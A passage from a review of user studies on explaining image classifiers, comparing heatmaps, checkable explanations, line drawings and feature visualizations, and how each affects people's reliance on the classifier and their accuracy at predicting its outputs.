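*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found this pattern with AI advice that combined several kinds of data, though it did not test heatmaps. Participants correctly followed or overrode the advice in 61.8% of trials when they saw only the overall advice, and in 66.9% when they also saw written explanations and separate advice from each kind of data. The increase came from people following the advice more often, and they did not become better at recognising bad advice. Across the experiment, they overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected advice that was right.

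Greater agreement with the classifier also explains why radiologists with heatmaps had fewer false alarms but overruled fewer wrong predictions. But heatmaps do not always increase agreement. In the mammography study, they halved the influence of false recommendations. Müller also describes a study in which heatmaps made people agree more with the classifier's uncertain predictions and less with its confident ones, which a general increase in agreement could not produce.

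### Expecting the classifier to see what people see

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, by Yang, Folke and Shafto, gives the most exact account of how people interpret a heatmap. It proposes that people first assume the classifier would choose the label they would choose themselves. They then compare the heatmap with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and shift their belief towards the label whose imagined map is more similar. In mathematical terms, this is Bayes' rule:

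P(label | map) ∝ P(label) · exp(−λ · (1 − similarity))

P(label) is the person's belief before seeing the map. The similarity is 1 if the real and imagined maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. The number λ sets how quickly belief falls as the maps diverge.

In one of their trials, the network labelled an image "quill" and participants chose between "quill" and "toaster". Suppose a participant gives "toaster" a 70% chance at first, the heatmap has a similarity of 0.3 to their imagined map for "toaster" and 0.7 to the one for "quill", and λ is 3:

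- toaster: 0.7 × e^(−2.1) = 0.086
- quill: 0.3 × e^(−0.9) = 0.122

The chance of "quill" rises from 30% to 0.122 / (0.086 + 0.122) = 59%, so the participant now correctly expects the network's error.

To test the account, Yang and colleagues asked people which of two labels a network had given each of 89 images, apparently the same ones Folke and colleagues had used. The network had mislabeled 59 of them. One group of 41 people saw only the images, and another 46 also saw heatmaps. Other participants marked the regions they thought mattered for each label, which provided the imagined maps. The team had preregistered its hypotheses.

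People without heatmaps expected the network to choose the true label in 73% of their predictions. Heatmaps made people's predictions 14 percentage points more accurate when the network was wrong, but about three points less accurate when it was right. By these figures, heatmaps improve predictions overall only if the classifier is wrong on more than about 18% of images, close to the 14% implied by the earlier study. The effect also varied a lot between images, and heatmaps made predictions worse for 33 of the 89.

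The formula's predictions for individual images had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Part of this must come from P(label), the starting belief that Yang and colleagues measured directly in the group without heatmaps. A version of the formula that used only this belief fitted people's answers less well. The difference in average squared error was significant but small, at 0.014 on a scale where the largest possible error is 1.

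The account explains the main pattern for questions about the classifier. Heatmaps correct a mistaken assumption that the classifier is right, so they add little when it is right. The account also explains the driving study by Qi and colleagues, in which people were already looking at the features that mattered to the detector and learned nothing from the heatmaps. It also explains the failure on foxes. If a person would highlight the ears for both species, the two similarities are equal and cancel out in the formula, so the person's belief doesn't change.

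But the formula describes how people guess a label from a map of the same image, which doesn't require them to learn how the classifier will label other images. It also explains little about errors that people already know about. Shen and Huang told their workers that every label was wrong, so the workers had no false trust to correct, yet the heatmaps made them worse at the task. Nor does the formula cover the decisions people make with a classifier's advice. A map that highlights the bones is very unlike what a clinician would draw for pneumonia, but clinicians who saw such maps from a biased classifier still did much worse than without its advice.

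### Answers that are cheap to check

Fok and Weld argue that the value of an explanation in decision support depends on whether it helps people check the AI's answer, and hardly at all on whether they understand how the AI reached it. In their example, if an AI only reports that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze or trust the AI blindly. If it also draws the path, the person can see within seconds whether the path crosses a wall.

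An explanation that lets people tell whether an AI is right can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that is right on only 10%, with explanations that always let the person tell when it is right. The person accepts the AI's correct answers and classifies the remaining images alone, so together they are right on 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of images. Researchers call this complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI are more accurate together than either would be alone.

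To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations made the answer checkable in five of these tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, the team did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but it also did so without explanations. These results fit the theory very well, but the fit may be inflated because Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable after the results had been published. Only three of the 29 tasks were image classification, and none of those is among the five with checkable answers.

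Most explanations of image classifiers, in their view, fail in one of two ways. If the classifier is wrong for a plausible reason, the explanation does not help the person notice the error. If it is right for a bad reason, the person may reject a correct label or have to solve the problem from scratch, which saves no time. Even in the maze example, the explanation can confirm that a way out exists but cannot rule one out, since a proposed path that crosses a wall does not prove that every other path is blocked.

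The theory fits the finding that heatmaps helped with circuit boards but did little for pneumonia. It fits the mammography result less well. It also doesn't apply to lessons, where the learner already has the right answer, or to the search for a spurious cue. Fok and Weld limit their claim to decision support and accept that explanations may be useful for finding flaws.

It also matters whether people do the checking. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people AI answers to questions about documents. Some had only the document, while others also had either the relevant passages or an explanation from a language model. Both kinds of help made checking more efficient without reducing overall accuracy. But people relied on the AI less when they had the passages and more when they had the explanation, and this greater reliance was associated with poorer detection of the AI's errors. The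 passages let people compare the answer with the source, while a fluent explanation can make them feel that the answer has already been checked.

### Changing the map, the reader or the question

Heatmap designers can reply that these failures come from current displays, not from visual explanation itself. One proposal is to match the map to what the user wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts users' questions by whether they ask about one label ("why husky?") or compare two ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern a narrow class or a broad group such as dogs. A map highlighting fur texture might help explain why the animal was labeled a husky and not a shih-tzu, but be irrelevant to why it was labeled a dog and not a cat.

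They also propose four faithfulness scores for such maps. For a map that explains why a network chose class B over class A, one score works like deletion, but after each step it records the difference between the two classes' probabilities:

difference = P(A) − P(B)

The score is high if removing the highlighted pixels quickly shifts the network's prediction towards A, which shows that the network used those pixels to tell the two classes apart. Someone looking at the two foxes needs this kind of comparison, but the score doesn't measure whether a person would recognise the difference.

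The best evidence that comparisons help people comes from Wang and Vasconcelos, who used them in lessons on warblers. The effect of comparisons is less clear when they are offered as advice. When Nguyen and colleagues showed people rival bird species, the participants caught more of the classifier's errors but also rejected more of its correct labels. Fok and Weld's maze example suggests why comparisons might still be necessary. To tell which of three exits is closest, a person needs to see the shortest path to each, because a path to one exit doesn't show whether another is closer.

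Another approach replaces the heatmap with a clearer picture. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turns the features behind a label into a line drawing. For a face that a network labels "disgusted", the drawing emphasises lines such as the wrinkles around the nose. In the main test, 176 people saw drawings, heatmaps or photographs of faces for a fraction of a second, then chose among six expressions and named the facial movements they had noticed. They recognised the network's label and the movements behind it much better from the drawings than from the heatmaps. At the shortest exposure, about 33 milliseconds, they also recognised the label better from the drawings than from the photographs.

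This shows that a drawing can convey a feature that a heatmap cannot. But the comparison put heatmaps at a disadvantage, because people saw them without the photograph underneath. People did better with a version that kept the highlighted parts of the photograph visible. Participants also had to say which expression the picture conveyed, not whether the network was right. For faces, the method adjusts each drawing to resemble the predicted label as well as the photograph, so the drawing could make a wrong label look more convincing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people could find the network's errors.

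Training people to read the explanations is a third possibility, but there is little evidence on it. Müller found only two studies that examined experience with AI and one that examined knowledge of the subject. In the study of subject knowledge, experienced radiologists looking for fractures did better with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Colours mattered more for the less experienced, who did better with an ordinary heatmap than with one that used red and blue for the presence or absence of a fracture. In the experiment with artificial plots, many people stayed near chance even after practising with fully correct maps.

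Müller advises choosing tasks in which the main difficulty is knowing where to look. Older research on visual inspection supports this. When people searched images for a target while a machine marked likely places, correct marks consistently helped. Müller could not test whether heatmaps do the same, because the target-detection studies in the review did not separate the benefit of the heatmap from the benefit of the AI's prediction. The factory experiment by Senoner and colleagues did separate them, and produced the clearest gain for any group of specialists.

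The quality of the map also matters more in such tasks. When people guessed ages or judged familiar objects, even badly distorted maps barely reduced their performance, presumably because they did not need the locations the maps highlighted. In a simulated quality inspection that Müller describes, people shown misplaced highlights performed worse than people shown none, and misplaced highlights reduced performance more than any other kind of error by the AI or its explanation.

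## Do human tests of feature visualizations show the same pattern?

A feature visualization is meant to show what a single unit inside the network responds to, whereas a heatmap concerns the label of one photograph. In these studies a unit is usually a whole feature map, and its activation is the average of the values in that map. To make the picture, a computer starts with random noise, works out how to change each pixel to raise the unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly and repeats this many times. This procedure alone gives noisy pictures, so designers add rules that make them look more natural.

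To test feature visualizations on people, researchers show participants reference images that strongly activate a unit, often next to images that activate it very little. Participants then choose which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time. The reference images can be synthetic images or real photographs, so the same task can compare the two.

### Synthetic images and real photographs

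Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced this test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network on which researchers had developed much of feature visualization. In a laboratory, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs from ImageNet. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance.

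Participants were more accurate with the photographs than with the synthetic images, although the photographs were meant to be an easy baseline to beat. When participants answered correctly, they were also more confident and nearly four seconds faster with the photographs.

A second experiment included 13 lay people and 10 experts, who did about equally well. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later repeated the comparison online with 260 Mechanical Turk workers, as part of *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

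| Experiment | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, ten experts | 82% | 92% |
| Laboratory, 23 people, nine strong and nine weak examples | 72% | 91% |
| Laboratory, 23 people, one strong example only | 64% | 73% |
| Online, 260 workers | 65% | 84% |

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage, because participants also have to choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network responds to real images. The reply is reasonable, since supporters of synthetic images had claimed that these images isolate the feature a unit responds to. If so, people should be able to recognise that feature in a photograph.

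### Covering part of the photograph

Zimmermann and colleagues tested this claim more directly in a 2021 study. In photographs, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so a viewer cannot tell whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the rest of the face. A synthetic image that shows only eyes might make this clear. Someone who understood the unit would then know that covering the eyes affects its response more than covering the ears.

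Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a plain square covering 16% of the image. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced the activation least. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. The experiment covered 18 units of GoogLeNet and had five groups of 50 Mechanical Turk workers each.

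One group saw no reference images. The others saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most to the unit. The blurred photographs are similar to heatmaps because they show people where to look.

| Basis for the choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or the mixture | 66–67% |
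| Simple rule: choose the copy with the main object less covered | 63% |
| Simple rule: choose the copy with the plainer area covered | 63% |

All four kinds of reference image were significantly better than having none, but no kind was significantly better than another. Even the blurred photographs, which marked the important patch, were not significantly better than ordinary ones.

The seven-point gain from synthetic images may also be an overestimate. Workers who saw reference images had to get every trial in a practice block right before continuing, but workers who saw none did not. The groups may therefore have differed in skill or attention as well as in what they saw.

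The score for the main-object rule is an average over three of the researchers, who judged the photographs separately. Using their majority vote instead raises it to 70%, higher than any group of workers scored, though pooling votes might have raised the workers' scores too.

Carelessness does not explain the workers' low scores, since two of the researchers did the whole task themselves and scored only one to six points higher. Accuracy varied much more between units than between kinds of reference image. The test is also limited because a square that covers 16% of a photograph is poorly suited to telling an eye from a face.

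Newer synthetic images may be better. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduces a new way to make them and uses a similar occlusion test with 191 people. Each group saw either the older synthetic images, one of two versions of the new ones, or no images. No group saw photographs, so the study cannot show whether the new images are better than real examples.

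### Larger and newer networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and units in later networks might be easier to understand. A larger network has more units, so each might specialise in one thing. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They ran the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 people. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable numbers, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

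With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not significant, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network that had both. Training a network to resist adversarial images made its synthetic images more useful, but photographs still helped more.

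The 80% figure is for the easiest version of the task, in which the two photographs come from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range. The team also tested less extreme photographs for two of the networks. When the more strongly activating photograph came from around the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy dropped sharply with photographic references and almost to chance with synthetic ones.

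The 2023 study had no group without reference images. The 2026 control experiment by Colin and colleagues partly fills this gap. Its baselines were 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer when people had to rely mostly on elimination. For example, if the weakly activating images all show corn, a participant can reject the photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to.

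In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Those scores are about 23 and 26 points above the new baselines, so the transformer has the larger gain. The order is uncertain because the gap is small and the scores come from different experiments. Even so, ResNet-50's three-point lead in raw scores is weak evidence of a larger gain, because the baselines differ by six points.

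Elimination probably does not explain why people do better with photographs than with synthetic images. In the laboratory test with a single strongly activating example, people had no weakly activating images to use for elimination, and they still did nine points better with a photograph.

In the 2026 study, how well people located or described a network's features was not significantly related to the network's accuracy on ImageNet or to how well it divided a scene into objects. The study included only six networks, so it could have missed a moderate relationship.

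The two studies differ on whether units that respond to a small area are easier for people to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship across single units in 2023, while Colin and colleagues later found a strong one across the averages of six networks. Colin and colleagues also used different tasks and sparse autoencoder features, either of which could explain the difference.

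### Units and directions

People may also struggle because they are shown single units, which often respond to several unrelated things. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this with three experiments in a paper first released as *Local vs distributed representations* (2024). For each unit, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used CRAFT to find a direction that was often strong in them. Participants saw photographs selected using either the unit or the direction, and no synthetic images.

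The first experiment used the standard test. In the other two, the team tried to prevent elimination by choosing weakly activating photographs from the same or similar classes as the strongly activating ones.

| Network and test | Single units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, similar classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

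Directions were significantly easier than units in all three experiments. The advantage did not shrink when the classes were similar, so it probably did not come from elimination, although the researchers looked through the trials and concluded that they had only partly removed that shortcut. The two networks looked about equally understandable with units, but ResNet-50 looked more understandable with directions.

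The team then tested, without participants, how much these directions affect the network's decisions. They set a direction or a unit to zero and measured how far the class score fell. Directions and units mattered about equally in ResNet-50, and directions mattered slightly more in VGG-16. The directions are therefore easier for people to recognise without being less relevant to the label. But participants did not have to predict a label, and *Local vs distributed representations* describes its task as a stand-in for interpretability, chosen because the usual tests are hard to run on so many features.

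Recognising a feature may not be enough to predict a label. In tests by Fel and colleagues, people could usually recognise CRAFT's concepts, but the concepts did not help them predict how the classifier would label images of foxes.

### Where the results agree

The results of the occlusion test look much like those of the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, which used images of cats and horses. Synthetic images raised accuracy from 60% to 67% in the occlusion test, and heatmaps raised it from 55% to 61% in the cat and horse study. Both gains were significant, but in both cases a simple rule that didn't use the explanations did about as well or better.

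Photographs did at least as well as synthetic images in every comparison here. Real examples also did well as explanations of whole decisions. The plain image grid in Sixt and colleagues' study and the nearest neighbours in Nguyen and colleagues' 2021 study were competitive with more elaborate methods, although the nearest neighbours misled people about dog breeds.

How good a synthetic image looked was a poor guide to how useful it was. Developers of feature visualization had picked out units whose synthetic images looked especially clear. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people did only slightly better with these units than with randomly chosen ones. Participants also rated, on a scale from −100 to 100, how intuitive they found the synthetic images for three of the hand-picked units. Their ratings varied widely and averaged close to neutral, although the images did help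 them choose.

People's confidence sometimes matched their performance. In the laboratory, they were more confident with photographs, which did help them more than synthetic images. In the online repeat, workers seemed more confident with synthetic images than the laboratory participants had been, but they scored lower.

The 2026 results also showed that people understood a network's features no better when the network relied on the same image regions as they did. This is similar to the failure of heatmaps on foxes, where knowing the region was not enough.

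Some of these researchers connect tests of feature visualizations with user studies of explanations. Sixt and colleagues cite the finding that examples can be more useful than feature visualizations, alongside evidence that people often rely on a classifier's outputs instead of its explanations. Borowski and colleagues list their study in a table with user studies of explanations for whole decisions, including those by Chu, by Shen and Huang, and by Alqaraawi. But in their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues distinguish their interest in a network's internal workings from explaining decisions to users.

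### Why the percentages do not compare

In the first laboratory test, feature visualizations raised accuracy by about 30 points compared with no reference images, a much larger effect than heatmaps usually have. But participants without reference images had only two unrelated photographs and no clue about the unit. In a heatmap study, people without explanations still know what a wolf is and have often seen some of the classifier's outputs. When Zimmermann and colleagues used a task in which people could reason from the photograph alone, the gain from feature visualizations fell to seven points.

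The same score can therefore mean different things in different tests. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic images in that laboratory test and about 82% of the time with Grad-CAM on wolves and huskies, but the baseline was close to 50% in the first test and about 62% in the second. The reference images also stayed on the screen in the first test, while people in the second had to apply what they had learned to new photographs without heatmaps.

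The choice of test images further widens the gap between the scores. Tests of units mostly use the photographs that activate a unit most and least strongly, which makes the task as easy as possible. Prediction is harder in heatmap tests because they often include many of the classifier's errors.

Computed scores also seem to work better for units than for heatmaps. The usual heatmap scores predict people's results poorly, but according to Colin and colleagues, a later automated version of the two-photograph test, based on how similar images look, correlates with people's results. This is not very surprising, because the program does almost the same task as the participants, and much of that task is matching photographs by appearance. A high score from such a program may also reflect the same shortcuts, and it would not show that anyone could predict the network's label.
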